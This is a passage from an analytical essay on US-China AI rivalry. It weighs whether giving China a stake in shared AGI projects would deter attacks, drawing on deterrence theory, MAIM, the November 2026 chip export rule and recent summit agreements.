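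American companies have since made distillation harder. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese developers. Z.AI, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release was delayed. One source blamed this partly on the increasingly effective safeguards.

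The reply is right that access to a product leaks some of its abilities, but the owner can reduce the leak without cutting off every customer. To do that, the owner has to watch or limit heavy use, and a government that relied on the model for its hospitals and ministries would be a heavy user. So the more tightly the leading state guards against copying, the less the access is worth as a stake.

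Distillation has given Chinese developers an accidental stake in the survival of American models, much as spying gave the Soviet Union a stake in the 1940s, because they can't learn from a model that no longer exists. American companies are now taking that stake away. This probably matters little for peace, since one company's training costs would hardly sway a government deciding whether to attack.

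### Can a coalition be more frightening than one country?

If the drawbacks of admitting a rival seem too great, the obvious alternative is to share with allies only. An allied project would have more money, chips and scientists than a national one, so it might cause a larger shift in power.

In one case of Powell's model, the rival attacks if the leading state's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. Suppose AGI would raise that chance by 20 points for the United States alone and by 30 points for the United States with eight allies. The rival would tolerate the national project and attack the shared one. The shared project would also leave the rival with fewer chip suppliers and customers, because countries that might have stayed neutral would be on the American side.

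But allies may restrain the leading state. Mueller, like Belfield, thinks this restraint might reassure Beijing even if the group excluded China.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the rival fears. If it fears a reckless American president, including allies helps, as long as they have real power over the project. If it fears that a group of hostile countries will leave it permanently behind, each new member makes the problem worse. Adding allies that supply money and equipment but have no veto would shift power further against the rival while doing little to restrain the project.

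### Fear of losing trade

Exclusion can also threaten something that a rival already has. Liberals argue that trade prevents war because war would interrupt trade. Realists reply that trade makes states dependent on foreigners, which gives them a reason to seize what they need. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the effect of trade depends on what a dependent state expects. A state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to lose supplies it can't replace foresees its decline and may fight while it is still strong.

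Invented numbers can illustrate a simple version of his argument. Suppose trade is worth 100 to a state while it lasts, and losing it is worth minus 150 because the state's economy has come to rely on imports. If the state thinks trade has a 90 per cent chance of continuing, peace is worth 75 to it. At 30 per cent, peace is worth minus 75. A state that expected war to leave it at minus 50 would keep the peace in the first case and fight in the second, and the two options would be equal at 40 per cent.

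A state that had never relied on the trade would value peace at zero and have no reason to fight. Using access to AI as a stake is therefore risky, because access makes a rival dependent, and a dependent rival that expects to lose access may be more dangerous than one that never had it.

Japan in 1941 is the best-known case. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon stopped the oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut off trade. Japan had stored enough oil for perhaps two years, or less if its fleet had to fight. Its naval leaders argued that Japan grew weaker each month it waited, while the United States was building a much larger navy. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began advancing towards the oilfields of South-East Asia.

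Copeland's critics object that Japan brought the embargo on itself, though they don't deny that it influenced the decision. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and could probably have recovered its oil supply by withdrawing. Michael Barnhart, in *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), traces Japan's expansion to army officers who had concluded from the First World War that the country must become self-sufficient. Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), puts more weight on political deals at home, in which the army and navy each supported the other's plans for expansion. If they are right, Japan's fear of losing trade resulted partly from its own aggression.

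The critics seem right about how Japan got into this position, but Copeland's theory still explains well why it attacked in 1941 instead of waiting. Mueller also cites Japan as an example of a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel much the same.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule to stop this (BIS, 2026).

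The rule took effect four days later. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

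American policy on chip exports to China has changed direction within the year. In January the United States loosened its rules on selling some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, by replacing presumed refusal with case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*). In May it confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences wherever they operate (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). By Copeland's argument, these reversals are themselves harmful, because China can't rely on access even when it has it.

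There is fairly good evidence that the restrictions are slowing Chinese development. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months, but The Business Times reported that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The chip rule could also push Z.AI's late flagship into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the chip rule and the safeguards against distillation. But they are still making progress. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

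None of this is evidence that China wants to attack anything, because release dates show only how much computing power a company has. Evidence of hostile intent would include Chinese officials linking chip controls to the use of force, or military units preparing to strike data centres. A government cut off from American chips could just as well spend more on its own chip industry or bargain for licences.

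China's position also differs from Japan's. It makes its own chips, though less advanced ones, and some foreign data centres may get licences to keep serving it. It has nuclear weapons, so it need not fear invasion. It faces no deadline like the one Japan's shrinking oil stocks set. If China believed AGI was very close, it could face such a deadline, because a year's delay might then seem to put it behind permanently.

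The rule does remove a small Chinese stake in South-East Asian data centres. Chinese companies that rented machines there would have suffered if the machines had been destroyed. The Business Times reports that some Asian data centres are now looking for American customers to replace the Chinese ones. Where they succeed, an attack on the building would badly hurt China's main competitor without hurting China.

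### The wait between announcement and delivery

A plan to include China instead would not immediately remove the danger of an attack. China would learn that a large shift in power was coming as soon as the United States announced a shared project, but it would benefit only later. Governments have to ratify a treaty, data centres take years to build, and a company pays no dividends until it has something to sell. Until then, China would have strong reason to attack and no benefits from the project to lose. An attack might also work best while the sites were unfinished.

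Suppose a national project has a 1 per cent chance of attack each year. A larger shared project would have a 2 per cent chance until the rival receives something, and 0.5 per cent afterwards.

| Project | Chance of an attack within ten years |
|---|---|
| National project | 9.6% |
| Shared project that delivers after four years | 10.5% |
| Shared project that delivers after one year | 6.3% |

With these numbers, the shared project would be more dangerous than the national one if the rival had to wait more than about three years for its stake, even though the stake works well to discourage an attack once the rival has it.

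The leading state could shorten the wait by first offering things that already exist. For example, the United States could license overseas data centres to serve Chinese companies again on the day it announced a project. China would immediately have something to lose, because Washington could withdraw the licences if China broke the agreement. But China could also use those data centres to train its own models before the United States knew whether China would keep the agreement. Sharing finished products such as new medicines would add much less to China's technological capabilities, but it would also give China much less to lose.

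## Would the United States and China choose this over threats, defences or restraint?

Until a rival receives its stake, something else has to discourage it from attacking. A government might decide that this protection is enough and never offer a stake.

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three approaches a leading state can take to avert attacks on AI development. It can protect and preempt, so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed; threaten and respond, so that the consequences of attacking look too severe; or reassure and reward, so that leaving the project alone looks more attractive. A shared project belongs to the third approach.

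### Defences and threats

To protect its AI industry, a state can hide its sites, spread them out, harden them and keep spare capacity. These measures work even if no one believes a threat or a promise. But the state pays for most of them in advance, and a rival can attack whichever weak point remains. Mueller also notes that poor odds deter an attacker only if trying takes some effort or risk. Some attacks on AI would take so little of either that a rival might try them with almost no chance of success. This approach also includes preemptively destroying the rival's means of attack, which could itself start a war.

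Threats may be cheaper, at least for the United States, which already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. They work best against large attacks. Nobody would expect a nuclear response to a small act of sabotage, and the victim may not know whom to punish. Retaliating in kind might also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, because it could gladly accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for damage to the leader's. According to Mueller, though, attacks small enough to hide will often do less harm.

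### Where rewards fall short

If Beijing welcomed American leadership in AI, the United States would no longer have to worry about a Chinese attack. Mueller calls this an ambitious hope at present. He suspects that reassurance and rewards will work better on other countries than on China, and that China may likewise expect them to work better on other countries than on the United States. He still thinks the approach deserves attention, because a state decides whether to attack by comparing war with the peace available to it.

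Besides money, his examples include American and Chinese companies developing AI together or exchanging technology. The United States could also open its projects to outside scrutiny to calm suspicions about its ambitions, or even leave its AI infrastructure deliberately vulnerable so that China could punish it for misusing its lead.

One of the three obstacles Mueller sees is that reputations change slowly. Foreign governments that already distrust the United States will nearly always find some action or remark that confirms their suspicions, and they will give more weight to actions than to words. Racing hard makes it more difficult to reassure them, but slowing down might not change many minds. Beijing would probably react the same way to a shared project that also aimed to extend the American lead, as Forethought's would.

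A state's exposure to punishment reassures its rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. Nuclear weapons create that belief because a few warheads can destroy so much. American AI is spread across many sites and several private companies, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be hard physically and politically.

The last obstacle is that a government can stop providing a reward. Mueller thinks rewards work best when the benefits continue only while the recipient behaves well, and when neither side would gain much by breaking the deal. A yearly supply of chips fits that description better than a share of profits from a technology that doesn't exist yet. But the leading state could still cut off the chips once it no longer feared an attack.

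### A standoff that ends in sharing

MAIM relies mainly on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. If one state bids for dominance, the others will sabotage its project before it succeeds, and since every state can foresee this, none should try. This requires no treaty, only that each government recognise that its own project is vulnerable to sabotage and that its rivals would attack it.

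This differs from ordinary retaliation because the sabotage itself removes what the rival fears, so it works whether or not the victim finds out who was responsible.

Hendrycks and colleagues still want governments to manage the standoff. States would make clear to each other how they might escalate from spying to sabotage to missile strikes. They would build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. They would also agree not to put their data centres out of reach, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. Burying the largest centres would take three to five times as long as building normal ones, and rivals could sabotage them during construction.

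Hendrycks and colleagues leave shared benefits to the final stage of their proposal. They don't want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that ordinary uses of AI will meanwhile make countries richer, governments will see more to gain from trade, and relations will improve. States could then jointly supervise a slow "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help, and build superintelligence with "negotiated benefit-sharing". The proposal gives no details about shares, votes or where the machines would be.

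This plan therefore treats peace as a condition for sharing, while supporters of inclusive institutions hope sharing will bring peace about. The plan fits the record since 1945 better, because states have mostly shared militarily important projects with states they already trusted. Hendrycks and colleagues show little enthusiasm for starting with a shared laboratory. They treat a "CERN for AI" as a variant of giving one project a monopoly, and say policymakers have taken less interest in it.

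### How much can a rival see?

MAIM works only if governments can tell when a project has become dangerous. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons to doubt that they can:

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that it had built unusually cheaply.
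- Progress may come in bursts that are over before anyone can respond.
- The work is spread across many laboratories.
- Spying to check on a project looks much like spying to steal from it, so it can raise tensions by itself.

A government could miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

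False alarms could be common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in any year there is a 5 per cent chance that the leading state's project is about to make it dominant. The rival's spies raise the alarm about a dangerous project 80 per cent of the time and about a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. Only about 30 per cent of alarms would then be real. In the earlier example of uncertainty, that would be enough for the rival to attack if an attack cost 100, when it needed to be 22 per cent sure of the threat, but not if an attack cost 300, when it needed to be 67 per cent sure.

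| Chance of an alarm over a harmless project | Years with an alarm | Alarms that are real | Attack after an alarm, at a cost of 100? | At a cost of 300? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 30% | Yes | No |
| 2% | 5.9% | 68% | Yes | Yes |

Better inspection more than halves the number of attacks when attacking has few downsides for the rival. When the downsides are large, the rival launches attacks it would otherwise have avoided, because better inspection makes an alarm convincing enough to act on. That could be a problem for a shared institution that gave a rival excellent information but little else.

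In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that inspections and clear warnings would reduce them. They also reject the complaint that MAIM lacks a clear trigger for sabotage. Fully automated AI research is one such trigger, and most forecasts suggest that it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. Vague threats can also work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

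The reply is right that states would misjudge each other without MAIM. But Hendrycks and colleagues also advise governments to develop more ways of disabling AI projects by cyberattack, so that they don't have to use missiles. Attacks would then have less serious consequences for the attacker, so governments would need less evidence before launching them. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect other countries to become more accepting of such sabotage, which would reduce those consequences further.

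### Riding it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take nearly the opposite approach to vulnerability. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons as rivals acquire them. Their aim is for the country to avoid disaster whichever way the AI race goes and to keep its options open, rather than to win the race or slow it. They draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

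AGI Rideout gives a rival no stake. But if China adopted the same strategy, it would have less to fear from coming second. Its resilience also wouldn't depend on the leading state's good faith, whereas a promised share would.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered diseases and accidents. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, but sees the promises as a base for further measures.

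Mazarr has two main objections to MAIM. He doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He also thinks Hendrycks and colleagues have reversed the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they designed MAIM around the features of AI and that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are mostly unhelpful.

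The deeper disagreement is about how quickly AI will advance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so that no single moment gives one state dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals cannot close. If they are right, states would be most tempted to break a promise not to attack just when it mattered most. Mazarr concedes that a single sharp threshold could change the situation completely.

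The two sides also disagree about how to protect data centres. Mazarr wants to disperse, harden and even hide parts of the AI industry, while Hendrycks and colleagues fear that rivals will see these measures as a bid for dominance. The size and timing of the defences probably matter. A giant bunker that took several years to build would invite an attack before it was finished, but spreading ordinary data centres over more sites is less alarming and starts to help at once.

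### Holding back together

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that states would do better to cooperate. They represent the choice as a game between two countries and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds:

| Payoff to one country | Neither races | It races alone | Only the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
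| After counting the dangers of a race and the doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With cooperation and perhaps deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first version, each country races regardless of what the other does. In the second, racing is never worse than holding back. In the third, a country should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that the other will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the one-in-three threshold is an illustration. The third result also depends on raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which assumes that cooperation works. The game doesn't give either country the option to attack.

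The cooperation they have in mind includes binding safety rules, joint research on preventing misuse and keeping AI under control, and inspections to check that states comply. They admit that few people have worked out how to enforce such rules against a major power. They mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but sanctions can provoke a war, as when Japan responded to the 1941 oil embargo by attacking the United States.

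Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure about deterrence. It might buy time, but better algorithms and chips would eventually let states train dangerous systems without giant data centres. If projects became secure against cyberattack, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. They suggest that deterrence could give states time to find solutions through cooperation, unless the threats made both sides too hostile to cooperate.

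### Which of these fit a shared institution?

A government doesn't have to choose only one approach, and Mueller thinks it would be hard to. Most measures would help a shared institution in one way and get in its way in another:

| Approach | How it could help a shared project | How it could undermine one |
|---|---|---|
| Defences, including AGI Rideout | Any one attack does less damage | Secrecy keeps partners from seeing the work |
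| Retaliation | Members have a penalty for sabotage besides expulsion | The weapons that make threats believable also frighten partners |
| MAIM | A rival can still punish a broken promise | The host has to treat foreign engineers as possible saboteurs |
| Mazarr's mutual restraint | A promise not to attack covers the wait for benefits | Each side keeps a strong national programme |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's cooperation | Inspectors and common rules already exist | Limits on development may reduce the benefits to share |

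The best additions are probably those Mueller recommends under any strategy. Better methods for tracing a cyberattack would help members expel a saboteur without threatening anyone. Spare capacity is also fairly harmless, though enough of it would weaken a rival's ability to punish a broken promise.

MAIM is the hardest to combine with a shared project. A joint laboratory would be among the most powerful AI projects in the world and therefore an obvious target. Its members would also be preparing to disable each other's computers while asking each other for access to them. The 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would make the ability to disable computers part of the project's design by giving members a formal right to switch the machines off.

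Mazarr's plan fits much better, because a promise not to attack could take effect as soon as two governments announced a shared project, years before the project paid anyone. But the promise covers only attacks. A rival might also want the leading state to promise not to use its AI to threaten other states' survival, which is the restraint Patell and Guest analyse.

### Perhaps China would rather follow

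All these strategies would matter less if China did not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might prefer to be "fast followers". They could let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, obtain the results by espionage, and expect China to make better use of them. Sabotage would then be self-defeating. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

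Mazarr finds some support for this view. He writes that most reports on official thinking agree that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model, rather than a sudden strategic defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good public evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree about what this implies, because they assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do.

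However, a country can only choose to follow the leader if it is able to keep up. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. China is far stronger in AI than Russia, but it could reason similarly if American security improved and the United States pulled further ahead.

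If China is content to follow the United States in AI, it would not be planning to attack an American project, so giving it a stake in that project would not prevent an attack. The United States might then be the more likely attacker, because it would want to keep a lead that China was about to erase. None of the main designs for shared AI projects would give the United States a stake in Chinese projects.

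### What the two governments have agreed

China has its own proposal, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward at an annual conference in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. It is unclear how much of the organisation is operating yet. At the 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The United States is not one of the 28, and few of them could attack a Chinese AI project.

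Talks between China and the United States have moved slowly. The two governments discussed AI risks in Geneva in 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but neither side's official summary mentioned the competition over technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

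The main agreement came in September, when Xi visited Washington. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials had just held an AI dialogue. Trump said he expected no new guardrails from the summit. He wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and said China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

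The White House then announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term both leaders had agreed to use for AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the announcement didn't define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which leaves little room for a powerful joint institution. The term "super intelligence" is also awkward given Mueller's advice that a leading state should not exaggerate what AI will do for its power.

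The channel could still prevent some attacks. If a Chinese data centre failed without explanation, Beijing could ask whether the United States was responsible before it retaliated. But Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the answer. Neither country would lose anything of its own if the other's project were destroyed, either.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying AI should not launch major military actions by itself.

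The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the report by China's state news agency Xinhua, mentions neither guardrails nor an agreement on military AI. It quotes Xi only as saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version, but Xi was describing what the countries should do. By 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

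None of these agreements gives either country money, access, votes, staff or equipment in the other's AI projects. They might reduce accidents and misunderstandings, and a rule about human control could make a surprise attack by machines a little less likely. But Bessent also said American laboratories must keep their lead, and the United States tightened its chip rules only days before the Shenzhen meeting.

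The closest thing to a stake that China has been offered is permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own supply. If he is right, China would rather do without American chips than depend on them, and it might see a share in an American AI project the same way. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.
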